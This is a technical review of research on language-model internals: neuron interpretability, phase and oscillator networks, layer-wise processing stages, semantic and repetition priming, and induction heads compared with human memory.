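Examining what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it, may resolve part of the disagreement. Most earlier work, including that of Pichat and colleagues, judges a neuron by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines both. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation determines how much of this vector it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates in a text about the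 password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both texts it pushes the model toward the word "John". An automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't include the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than claiming that 99 percent of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. In a second part on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behavior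 about as well as trained methods did.

These results make it more reasonable than it seemed in 2023 to ask what a single neuron represents, but they do not confirm the categories that Pichat and colleagues assign. Many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen models in these studies, use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums from the same inputs, apply an activation function to one, and multiply the results. These neurons can have strongly negative activations, which is why Cammarata counts poles. They also respond strongly only when both sums are large, so they depend on joint activation. Neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, compute a single sum and lack this dependence, so findings about gated neurons may not apply to its first two layers.

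The label "unverified assertions" for neuron 121 is based on the tokens that activate it. To check it as Shone and Dunlap propose, one would find which words the neuron's output vector makes more likely, then switch the neuron off to see whether the model's predictions after "allegedly" change.

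## Phase and timing in brains, oscillator networks and transformer layers

Phase in the usual sense is about timing, unlike categorical phasing. It is an oscillation's position within its cycle, usually expressed as an angle. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so a signal at its peak is 180 degrees from one at its trough. A rhythm of 40 cycles per second repeats every 25 milliseconds, so two groups of nerve cells that follow this rhythm but fire 12.5 milliseconds apart have opposite phases, even if they fire at the same rate.

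### What neuroscientists have claimed for phase

One possible use of phase is to solve the binding problem. When a person sees a red square next to a blue circle, cells for red, blue, squares and circles all fire. A blue square and a red circle would activate the same cells, so firing rates alone don't show which color goes with which shape. In the theory of binding by synchrony, the cells for "red" and "square" fire together, and the cells for "blue" and "circle" fire together at a different moment. A cell's firing rate then shows whether its feature is present, and its timing shows which other features belong with it.

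Early recordings from cats fit this idea. *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex* describes how cells in the primary visual cortex synchronized in the gamma range, roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second, when they responded to parts of the same object, such as motion at different places.

In 2005, Pascal Fries made a broader proposal, communication through coherence. A group of cells is easier to excite at some points in its cycle than at others, so spikes have more effect if they arrive when the group is most excitable. Two groups can communicate well if their phases are suitably related and hardly at all otherwise. The brain could then reroute information within milliseconds without changing any connections. If selective attention works this way, that could explain why attention changes the synchrony between visual areas, a finding that *More Gamma More Predictions* credits to several research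 groups.

Coherence might instead result from communication. If one area sends strong rhythmic input to another, the second will tend to pick up the rhythm, whether or not the rhythm helps transmit the signal. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* describes this reverse explanation and notes that definitive causal evidence for Fries's hypothesis is still lacking.

Other objections concern gamma itself. According to *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*, skeptics point out that gamma is weak and comes in short bursts, that it depends on low-level features of the stimulus, and that travel delays disrupt the phase of signals. At 40 cycles per second, a delay of 5 milliseconds shifts the phase by 72 degrees. The review responds to the first objection by citing theoretical studies in which the mechanisms behind gamma can synchronize networks easily, without cells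 having to extract the rhythm from their input.

*Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* reports that coherence between two regions of the hippocampus peaks at only 0.2 to 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the slow gamma band. In a simple simulation, local gamma rhythms with no direct link produced coherence of 0.1 to 0.25 because they shared a slower rhythm. The recordings come from the hippocampus, so they don't refute the findings on attention in the visual cortex, but a shared slower rhythm could confound any measurement of coherence.

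### Why an ordinary neuron has no phase

Take two signals of strength 1 that oscillate at the same frequency with a phase difference of $\varphi$. Their sum is

$$\sin(t)+\sin(t+\varphi)=2\cos\left(\frac{\varphi}{2}\right)\sin\left(t+\frac{\varphi}{2}\right)$$

so it oscillates with strength $2\cos(\varphi/2)$.

| Phase difference | Strength of the sum |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 1 |
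| 180° | 0 |

If a neuron in a transformer's MLP layer receives two inputs of 1, each with a connection weight of 1, their sum is always 2. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) explains that the single number describing such a neuron represents something like a nerve cell's average firing rate, which doesn't record when the cell fires.

A positive and a negative input to an ordinary neuron can cancel, so the sign acts like a phase that can only be 0 or 180 degrees. But the same number encodes both sign and strength, so the neuron can't keep its activation at 1 and separately encode which other neurons it is grouped with. A transformer has to represent such groupings in some other way, for instance by moving information between tokens through attention.

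Many recent transformers, though not GPT-2 XL, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position in the text. These angles help attention heads take word order into account, but they don't mark which features belong together.

### Networks with a phase for each neuron

*Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) describes the Complex AutoEncoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. In this one, each activation is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the activation's strength and whose direction is its phase. All pixels start with a phase of 0, and the network learns to shift phases as it processes the image, without being told where the objects are.

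Each layer weakens inputs that are out of phase with the rest. Leaving out the bias, the strength of a neuron's response (before normalization and the activation function) is

$$m=\frac{1}{2}\left|\sum_i w_i z_i\right|+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i|z_i|$$

where the $z_i$ are the complex inputs. The first term adds the arrows, and the second adds only their lengths. Suppose both weights are 1 and the inputs have strengths 3 and 1. If their phases match, both terms give half of 4, and $m$ is 4. If they are opposite, the arrows add up to 2 and the lengths to 4, so $m$ is 3. The weaker input then contributes nothing, as if the network had disconnected it. Because objects with different phases interfere less with each other, the network has a reason to separate them.

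Löwe and colleagues tested this on grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, each containing either a few simple shapes or a handwritten digit and a shape. They grouped the output pixels by phase and scored how well the groups matched the true objects, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The network scored 1.00 with two or three shapes and 0.97 with a digit and a shape. Without the term that weakens out-of-phase inputs, the score for two shapes fell to 0.07, so the result depended on the phase mechanism.

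The score also fell to 0.67 when each image contained four objects. The variety of shapes did not cause the drop, because the network scored 0.97 on images with two objects drawn from five possible shapes. A circle seems to have room for only a few clearly separate phases, at least as this network used it. This is a kind of capacity limit, but on how many objects the network can keep apart rather than on how much it can process.

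The Complex AutoEncoder has phases but no rhythm, since nothing in it oscillates. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, added a process that unfolds over repeated steps. It uses the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators synchronize:

$$\dot{\theta}_i=\omega_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

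Here $\dot{\theta}_i$ is the speed at which oscillator $i$'s phase changes, $\omega_i$ is its natural speed, and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to oscillator $j$. The two tend to align if $J_{ij}$ is positive and move apart if it is negative. Suppose two oscillators are 90 degrees apart, with natural speeds of zero and a connection strength of 1 in each direction. In a time step of 0.1, each moves about 5.7 degrees toward the other, which reduces the gap to about 79 degrees.

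Miyato and colleagues replaced the angle with a vector $x_i$ of length 1, which can have more than two dimensions. The update is

$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\text{Proj}_{x_i}\left(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\right),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\lVert x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\rVert}$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ rotates the oscillator at its own speed, and $c_i$ pulls it in a direction that depends on the input. The projection keeps only the part of the pull that turns the vector, and the final division restores its length to 1. Training adjusts the rotations, the connections and the step size $\gamma$. The connections can be convolutional or depend on attention weights.

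The oscillators learned to help separate objects. On CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects, the network scored 88.5 out of 100 for grouping the pixels of the same object. The best rival, which used "slots" (separate containers that each hold one object), scored 92.9. On a measure of overlap with the true objects, the network scored 52.0 on photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, higher than all the other models tested, and 31.3 on the COCO photographs, where the best model scored 35.0.

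The oscillator networks also beat versions that repeated ordinary convolution or self-attention in the same way, so the improvement didn't come from repetition alone. But Miyato and colleagues grouped the features the network computed from the oscillators, not the phases themselves, so the scores don't show that each object had its own phase.

The network's most striking result was on Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than those in training. It solved 89.5 percent of them, compared with 34.4 percent for repeated self-attention and 5.2 percent for a transformer. Much of this gap came from extra computation at test time. Running more steps raised the oscillator network from 17 to 52 percent and repeated self-attention from 14 to 34 percent. To reach 89.5 percent, the researchers also started the oscillators in 4,096 random positions per puzzle and kept the answer with the lowest "energy",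 a measure of how poorly the oscillators agree with their connections and inputs. It is interesting that the energy could be used to identify correct answers, but 52 percent against 34 is the fairer comparison of the two updates.

These oscillators have no strength separate from their phase, unlike the neurons in binding by synchrony. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-length vector can't indicate whether a feature is present, whereas neurons can be silent. They therefore expect the network to do poorly on memory tasks.

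### Synchronization in a language model

*Kuramoto Attention* (Nunley, 2026) brought synchronization into a small language model. Each token is a set of phases, and softmax attention weights $A_{tu}$ determine how strongly token $t$ moves toward each earlier token $u$. For each phase, the direction of the update is $\sum_u A_{tu}\sin(\theta_u-\theta_t)$, the Kuramoto coupling term with attention weights as the connections. For example, if a token at 0 degrees gives weights of 0.75 to a token at 90 degrees and 0.25 to one at −90 degrees, the sum is 0.5, a moderate pull toward 90 degrees. A learned gate can strengthen or reverse this pull.

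With 5 million parameters, the model predicted computer code slightly better than a transformer of the same size, by 0.010 bits per byte on test data, and was about equal on Wikipedia text. With 1 million parameters, it did slightly worse on both. These models are very small (GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters), so it is unclear whether the approach would work in models large enough to be useful. The experiment shows that a language model can use synchronization, but it doesn't show whether ordinary language models do.

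Other researchers have drawn on theories of the brain more directly. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) bases an attention mechanism on communication through coherence, and *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) reports near-perfect synchrony within objects, and clear separation between them, on artificial images of simple shapes. Such models could be useful even if the theories are wrong. Their success would be only weak evidence for the theories, because the Kuramoto model is very general. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) lists fireflies, crickets and electric power grids among the systems that synchronize, and the Kuramoto model describes them without their physical details.

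### Layers as a stand-in for time

Although a standard transformer runs every token through the same layers, researchers can examine how early in those layers the right answer emerges and compare this with human reaction time. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) did this in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* for 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image models.

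In these tasks, people often feel drawn to a wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago comes to mind more easily. People either typed the capital or chose between the two cities. Other tasks involved sorting animals into categories (a whale is a mammal but seems like a fish), judging whether simple arguments were valid, and recognizing objects in distorted images. A sixth task, on gender stereotypes about professions, had no human data.

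To read a model's state partway through, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$\Delta_\ell=\log p_\ell(\text{correct})-\log p_\ell(\text{incorrect})$$

which is positive when the correct answer is ahead. Two measures summarize how this number changes. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. "Change of mind" is how far the model moves away from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, counting only the movement up to zero. If a model with five layers had values of −1, −2, −0.5, 1 and 3, its time to decision would be 4 and its change of mind would be 2.

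Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind was not higher for the stereotypes or the logical arguments. On the questions about capitals, a medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, first favored the tempting wrong city and then the correct one. The smallest GPT-2 model favored the wrong city throughout, while the largest Llama model always favored the correct one.

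Hu and colleagues then tested whether such measures help predict human responses. Their baseline included four measures of the model's final output, such as its uncertainty and the probability of the correct answer. They added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and compared the fit. In many combinations of model, task and measure, this improved predictions of people's accuracy, reaction time or other signs of difficulty, such as the path of their mouse cursor. In many other combinations, a layer-by-layer measure on its own explained almost none of the variation between questions. Larger models predicted people better when choosing between cities and judging arguments, but worse when sorting animals.

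In an earlier version of the study, adding up one image model's uncertainty over all layers significantly improved predictions of human accuracy in 94 percent of tests and of reaction time in 71 percent. But for Llama-2 13B, no layer-by-layer measure improved predictions about the logical arguments, although some did for the smaller and larger Llama-2 models.

The link to human reaction time may be weaker than some reported correlations suggest. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between human reaction time and the layer at which an image model solves a problem, with each further layer corresponding to about 31 milliseconds of extra reaction time. Judging from the reported statistics, this correlation appears to compare only 19 averages. After controlling for the model's confidence, the correlation was 0.16. *Growing a Neural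 Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) found a correlation of 0.15 between a network's processing time and human reaction time among the 60 percent of images that people classified fastest. Both relationships are probably real, but hard problems can take both people and networks longer even if they solve them in different ways.

### "Phase" as a stage of processing

Researchers also use "phase" for a stretch of layers with a shared function, a sense unrelated to oscillation. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes research on a "high-dimensional abstraction phase" in the middle layers of language models, where representations vary in more independent ways than in earlier or later layers.

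Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the best-known account of such stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighboring layers, without retraining. Outside a few sensitive layers, these changes left the models with 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia models, though GPT-2 models largely withstood that swap. Swapping two neighboring middle layers did even less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial when researchers deleted layers one at a time.

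From these and further measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention heads give more weight to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, improve, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the final prediction |
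| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words appear around the middle and peak at about 85 percent of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and words that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular words outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues caution that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. The deletions are good evidence that layers differ in importance, but the functions in the table rest more on correlations and earlier research. If the account is right, the two layers that Pichat and colleagues studied, out of 48 in GPT-2 XL, belong to the earliest and least typical part of the model. Studying their neurons may reveal little about how later layers select features.

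The stages also complicate using layers to measure processing time. If neighboring middle layers can be swapped with little effect, a decision at layer 20 instead of 21 may not mean that the model needed less processing. If early layers have not yet begun to form a prediction, an early preference for Chicago in the logit lens could reflect a poor translation of the layer's contents. Hu and colleagues partly address this second problem by also using the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, on the models where it was available. They found similar patterns.

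## Word priming and the attention heads that copy earlier text

Most researchers who test language models for priming place a prime before a target word and measure how much the target's surprisal changes, rather than using layers as a stand-in for reaction time. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits.

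### Related words in BERT and GPT-3

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, used this method on BERT, an early transformer that fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Their words came from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of human reaction times to thousands of word pairs. Each target had a related prime and an unrelated one, and the researchers put both in front of the same sentence. For the target "pilot", BERT received either "airplane. I want to become a ___" or "table. I want to become a ___". They defined facilitation as

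$$F=\text{Surp}(T\mid U,C)-\text{Surp}(T\mid R,C)$$

where $T$ is the target, $C$ the sentence, $U$ the unrelated prime and $R$ the related one. If "pilot" had a probability of 1/32 after "table" and 1/8 after "airplane", its surprisal would fall from 5 bits to 3, and $F$ would be 2.

The researchers tested 2,112 sets of words. Each target appeared in a neutral sentence ("the last word of this sentence is ___") and in ten others that ranged from very open to almost fully predictable. Related primes helped most in the neutral sentence, especially if they were synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category as the target. Primes helped less as the sentence made the target easier to predict. Similarly, in a 1988 experiment on people that Misra and colleagues cite, highly predictable sentences sped up responses only to the best completion, while more open sentences sped up responses to a wider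 range of words.

In predictable sentences, a related prime often made BERT worse. Given "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" after the unrelated prime "meteorite", the larger of two BERT models gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78. After "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five, its surprisal rose by more than 4 bits, and the model's best guess was "eggs". Misra and colleagues call this distraction. They then counted a prime as helpful only if it made the target more likely than both the unrelated prime and no prime did. By this standard, single-word primes helped the smaller model in fewer than half of the cases when sentences were at the eighth of ten levels of predictability or higher.

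Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, rejected this method because people in a lexical decision task don't complete sentences, and because small changes in the text can have large effects on a model's predictions. In GPT-3, "race" was about 40 times as likely in "car-race" as in "car race" (assuming the reported figures are natural logarithms). Digutsch and Kosinski instead took the embeddings of the two words from a GPT-3 model and calculated their cosine similarity.

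Digutsch and Kosinski compared the model's similarities for 6,646 word pairs with the reaction times of 768 students. The similarities had the same broad order as the human results, highest for strong associates such as "lime" and "lemon", lower for weaker ones such as "sour" and "lemon", and lowest for unrelated pairs. This three-way division explained 29 percent of the variation in the model's similarities but only 3 percent of the variation in reaction times. The researchers expected such a gap because tiredness and inattention add noise to human responses.

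The type of relation between words mattered more in GPT-3 than in people, for whom it made little difference. In GPT-3, antonyms such as "introvert" and "extrovert" ranked at the 68th percentile on average, while pairs that form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", ranked near the 30th. Digutsch and Kosinski conclude that GPT-3 organizes words more by meaning than by how often they occur together. However, OpenAI designed this model to capture similarity, so the result may not hold for the GPT-3 models that generate text.

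Cosine similarity is also the same in either order, and the model doesn't have to process one word before the other. Cosine similarity measures a lasting relation between two words that could cause priming, much like a link in a spreading-activation network, but it doesn't measure the effect of having just encountered a prime.

### Tests on newer models

In *Semantic Priming in GPT* (2025), Colombi and Strapparava returned to word probabilities to test GPT-4o mini, a much newer model than BERT or GPT-3. They took 250 target words from the Semantic Priming Project and wrote a sentence for each. For the target "above", the sentence was "The Ferrari finished six places ... the Mercedes", and it followed either the related word "below" or the unrelated word "postage".

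The researchers requested only the 15 most likely alternatives for each token, and in 40 percent of trials they could not recover the target from them. Among the 127 pairs with both values, targets were significantly more likely after related primes. When they filled in the missing values with statistical estimates, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088). They suggest that priming is more fragile in language models than in people.

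This is weak evidence of fragility. Targets that don't make the list usually have low probabilities, so estimates based only on the targets that do will tend to be too high. The second test also seems to have covered only a fraction of the data. It was a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between pairs, and the reported value (T = 441) gives p = 0.088 if there are about 49 pairs. With 250 pairs, the same value would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

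Researchers have also used language models to predict human reaction times directly. Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework*, examined trials in which the target followed the prime after 200 milliseconds. The cosine similarity of the two words in BERT's best layer correlated with reaction time at −0.21. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached −0.20, and the newer language models they tried did no better than BERT.

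To turn similarity into a time, Meghdadi and colleagues fed it into ACT-R, an established model of human cognition. In ACT-R, a prime spreads activation to related words, and the time needed to retrieve word $i$ depends on its activation $A_i$:

$$T_i=Fe^{-fA_i}$$

With $f$ set to 0.364, one additional unit of activation shortens retrieval time by about 30 percent. The version that best matched human data also assumed that a prime with many close neighbors passes less activation to each. BERT supplies only the strength of the links. The spreading and the timing come from a separate theory, so a good fit doesn't show that activation spreads this way inside BERT.

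### What changes when the subject is a language model

In a lexical decision task, people respond to a word they can already see. Surprisal depends on the probability a model gives a word before receiving it, so it is closer to expectation than to recognition. Psychologists try to separate the two by leaving very little time between prime and target, so that people can't consciously prepare for likely words. There is no equivalent control for a language model, because its output is always a prediction of the next word.

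Expectation may still explain much of how people process related words. The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. *Strong Prediction* reports that GPT-3's surprisal explained the size of this response better than the word's similarity to its context did.

In people, activation from a prime fades over time, but a transformer keeps the prime's keys and values unchanged for as long as the word remains in its context. Later tokens can still draw on them, much as if a person could look back at "nurse" while deciding whether "doctor" is a word. The prime may still lose influence as more tokens share the attention weight, or if some heads give more weight to recent tokens.

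Priming can also affect what a model writes. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) looks at word choice and meaning, as well as sentence structure, in text generated by seven models.

### Repeating the same word

The clearest recent evidence about delay comes from repetition priming, in which the prime and the target are the same word. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and eight were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

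In one experiment, the models classified words such as "tiger" as living or nonliving. Each word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. The margin was the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. It grew by 5.04 to 6.89 between the first and fourth appearances in the base models, and the number of words in between made no difference. The effect was weaker in most of the instruction-tuned models, and in five of them it shrank significantly as the number of words in between increased. In two instruction-tuned models, including the largest Qwen model, repetition made the correct answer less likely.

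Forty people did a similar task with ten of the words. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds to 539, and the improvement was smaller when more words came between exposures. In a second experiment, 38 people filled in blanks in sentences that had many possible completions. They produced the target 11.2 percent of the time without having seen it, 28.4 percent after one exposure and 41.7 percent after three. Base models again improved regardless of the distance between exposures, while all the instruction-tuned models improved less when it was longer.

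People, like the instruction-tuned models, were sensitive to delay, but repetition never made them worse on average. The models declined even though the earlier word was still in their context, so an effect can apparently fade with distance even if the memory behind it does not.

Ren and Wang interpret the difference as one between automatic processing in base models and controlled processing in instruction-tuned ones. A simpler explanation for much of the first experiment's result is that models copied earlier answers, which were still in the prompt. When "tiger" came up again, a model could find "tiger" followed by "living" and repeat the answer. When the researchers replaced these answers with dots, the average improvement in base models fell to 0.70, about 15 percent of the full effect. In instruction-tuned models, repetition now hurt on average. Most of the original effect therefore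 came from the earlier answer, not from easier processing of the word "tiger".

### How two attention heads copy a sequence

The mechanism behind this kind of copying is well understood, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer transformers contain induction heads, which complete a sequence by repeating what came next the last time. In the text "light cat table water ... cat", for example, an induction head makes "table" more likely to come next. It relies on a "previous token head" in an earlier layer.

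1. At the word "table", the previous token head gives most of its attention weight to the token just before it. It adds information to the residual stream of "table" indicating that "cat" came before.
2. When "cat" appears again, the induction head computes a query from it. The key at "table" now contains the information about "cat", so the query and this key match and their dot product is high.
3. The induction head gives "table" a large attention weight and copies information about "table" into the residual stream of the second "cat". This raises the probability of "table" as the next word.

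If the score at "table" were 6 and the scores at 99 other tokens were 0, softmax would give "table" a weight of 0.80. The key at "table" reflects the word before it, while the value carries "table" itself.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies these heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. This rules out heads that only complete familiar phrases.

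Induction heads may also help explain why models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts, a form of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In 34 transformers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at about the time induction heads formed. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models with only attention layers, ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

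### What happens without these heads

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out links in meaning between particular words.

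Five of the eight models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one. The base Mistral model favored repeating the word itself, and the two Llama models had almost no preference. Even when the preference was clear, the probability could be low. The instruction-tuned Mistral model gave the word that had followed the repeated one a probability of only about 4 percent.

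Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered this figure to 1.4 percent, while removing 100 random heads from outside the top 300 raised it to 6.9 percent. The contrast was less clear in the base Gemma model, where the probability fell from 7.1 percent to 0.2 percent without the induction heads and to 0.5 percent without random ones. Removing 100 heads may simply have damaged that model.

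The results were stronger when the prompt made the task clear. Bajaj and colleagues gave instruction-tuned Llama examples of letter lists followed by exact copies, then a new list to copy. The intact model produced the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Llama's flat response to a single repeated word therefore doesn't mean it lacks the copying mechanism.

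Ren and Wang also used ablations to find out what caused repetition priming. They removed the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of a word best predicted how much repetition helped. The numbers below are the improvement in the margin for the living/nonliving task.

| Model | Intact | Without ten selected heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
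| Qwen 2.5, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| LLaMA 3, instruction-tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction-tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 | not reported |

This is good evidence that a few heads cause much of the effect in base models. They may not all be induction heads in the strict sense, since the researchers selected them for attending to the repeated word and not to the token after it. The results for instruction-tuned models are harder to interpret. Attention to earlier occurrences hardly predicted priming in these models, so the selection may have missed the heads that cause it.

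### Induction heads and human memory

Psychologists study a related form of copying with free recall, in which people see a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, an effect called contiguity. They move forward more often than backward. The next word is the most common choice, followed by the previous word, then by words two places away.

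The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a slowly changing mental context:

$$t_i=\rho t_{i-1}+\beta t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what that word contributes, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context's length at 1. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, the context contains the latest word with a strength of 0.7, the one before it with 0.5 and the one before that with 0.36. Words close together in the list therefore have similar contexts. Recalling a word brings back its old context, which cues the word's neighbors in the list. If $\beta$ were 1, the context would hold only the latest word, and recall could proceed strictly in order.

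In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) point out that retrieval in CMR has the same structure as a variant of the induction mechanism. In that variant, an earlier head finds the first "cat" and passes its position to the induction head, which attends to the token after that position. In CMR, the word similarly retrieves its old context, and that context retrieves the next word.

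The researchers fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ were in a similar range to those for people. In most models, removing the 10% of heads that best matched CMR impaired in-context learning on ordinary text more than removing random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues caution that other properties of those heads could be responsible. It is also unclear whether large transformers contain anything like CMR's gradually updated context.

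Other results suggest a narrower resemblance. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and studied them with repeated lists of 500 tokens. Many heads favored the beginning of the list (primacy) or its end (recency), as people do in free recall. Others favored tokens near the earlier occurrence of the current one. In these heads, the scores fell off gradually only in the forward direction, and the researchers described the decline with

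$$ae^{-t/\tau}$$

where $t$ is the distance in tokens. The constant $\tau$ was mostly between 2 and 4. At the average of 3.1 for their small model, the effect falls to 37 percent of its initial strength after about three tokens and to 4 percent after ten. Human contiguity extends over much longer stretches, up to hundreds of seconds.

The models' output was even narrower. When a token was repeated, training increased the probability of the token that had followed it earlier by about tenfold, with no comparable increase for other neighbors. Mistry and colleagues eliminated this preference by removing the heads with high induction scores, about 5 percent of the total. Removing as many other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. In the study by Bajaj and colleagues, the larger models also showed a spike at the word after the recalled one, whereas people show a broad peak around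 the recalled word.

Part of the disagreement arises because Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to attention scores from before softmax. Softmax greatly exaggerates the differences between scores. If the following token has a score of 6 and two other neighbors have scores of 3 and 2, those neighbors receive only 5 and 2 percent as much attention weight as the following token. A head can therefore have a broad, humanlike curve of scores and still copy almost exclusively from one place.

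People and transformers may also show contiguity for different reasons. According to Ji-An and colleagues, a context that spans several words is useful to people because memory is unreliable. If they forget the next word on a list, its neighbors can still help them continue recalling the list. A transformer has exact access to every token in its context, so this backup is less useful to it.

### Heads that work against repetition

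A model that copied whenever it could would repeat itself too often. Interpretability researchers have found attention heads in GPT-2 that counteract this through copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, such a head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, simple copying could make a second "love" more likely, and copy suppression would leave more probability for "war".

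In experiments by Bajaj and colleagues, removing random heads often increased copying, which fits the idea that some heads counteract it. In the base Llama model, removing 100 random heads raised the probability of the following word from 0.10 to 0.93 percent. This doesn't show that the removed heads performed copy suppression, since they might have diluted copying in other ways.

Copy suppression resembles habituation, in which a person or animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. But habituation weakens the response to a stimulus when it arrives, while copy suppression makes the model less likely to predict a word next. Copy suppression can act after the word has appeared only once, and it doesn't wear off with rest. Unlike habituation, which may save effort, it adds computation. It is still useful because it corrects excessive copying, and training rewards accurate probabilities.

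A closer neural comparison might be repetition suppression, in which brain cells respond less strongly to familiar stimuli. Ren and Wang compare this with their largest instruction-tuned Qwen models, which gave earlier occurrences of a word less attention than an equal split across tokens would have. The parallel is loose, because an attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, not how strongly the network responds to a word. Repetition suppression in people also usually accompanies faster responses, whereas repetition made the correct answer less likely in the largest of these models. Ren and Wang acknowledge that this could reflect a general tendency to avoid repetition, learned during the models' additional training.

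### Why related words need another explanation

Induction heads can explain priming when the relevant sequence has already occurred in the text. If "doctor" followed "nurse" earlier, the heads can copy "doctor" when "nurse" appears again, which should make "doctor" more likely. This copying can't explain why "airplane" makes "pilot" more likely when "pilot" has not yet appeared.

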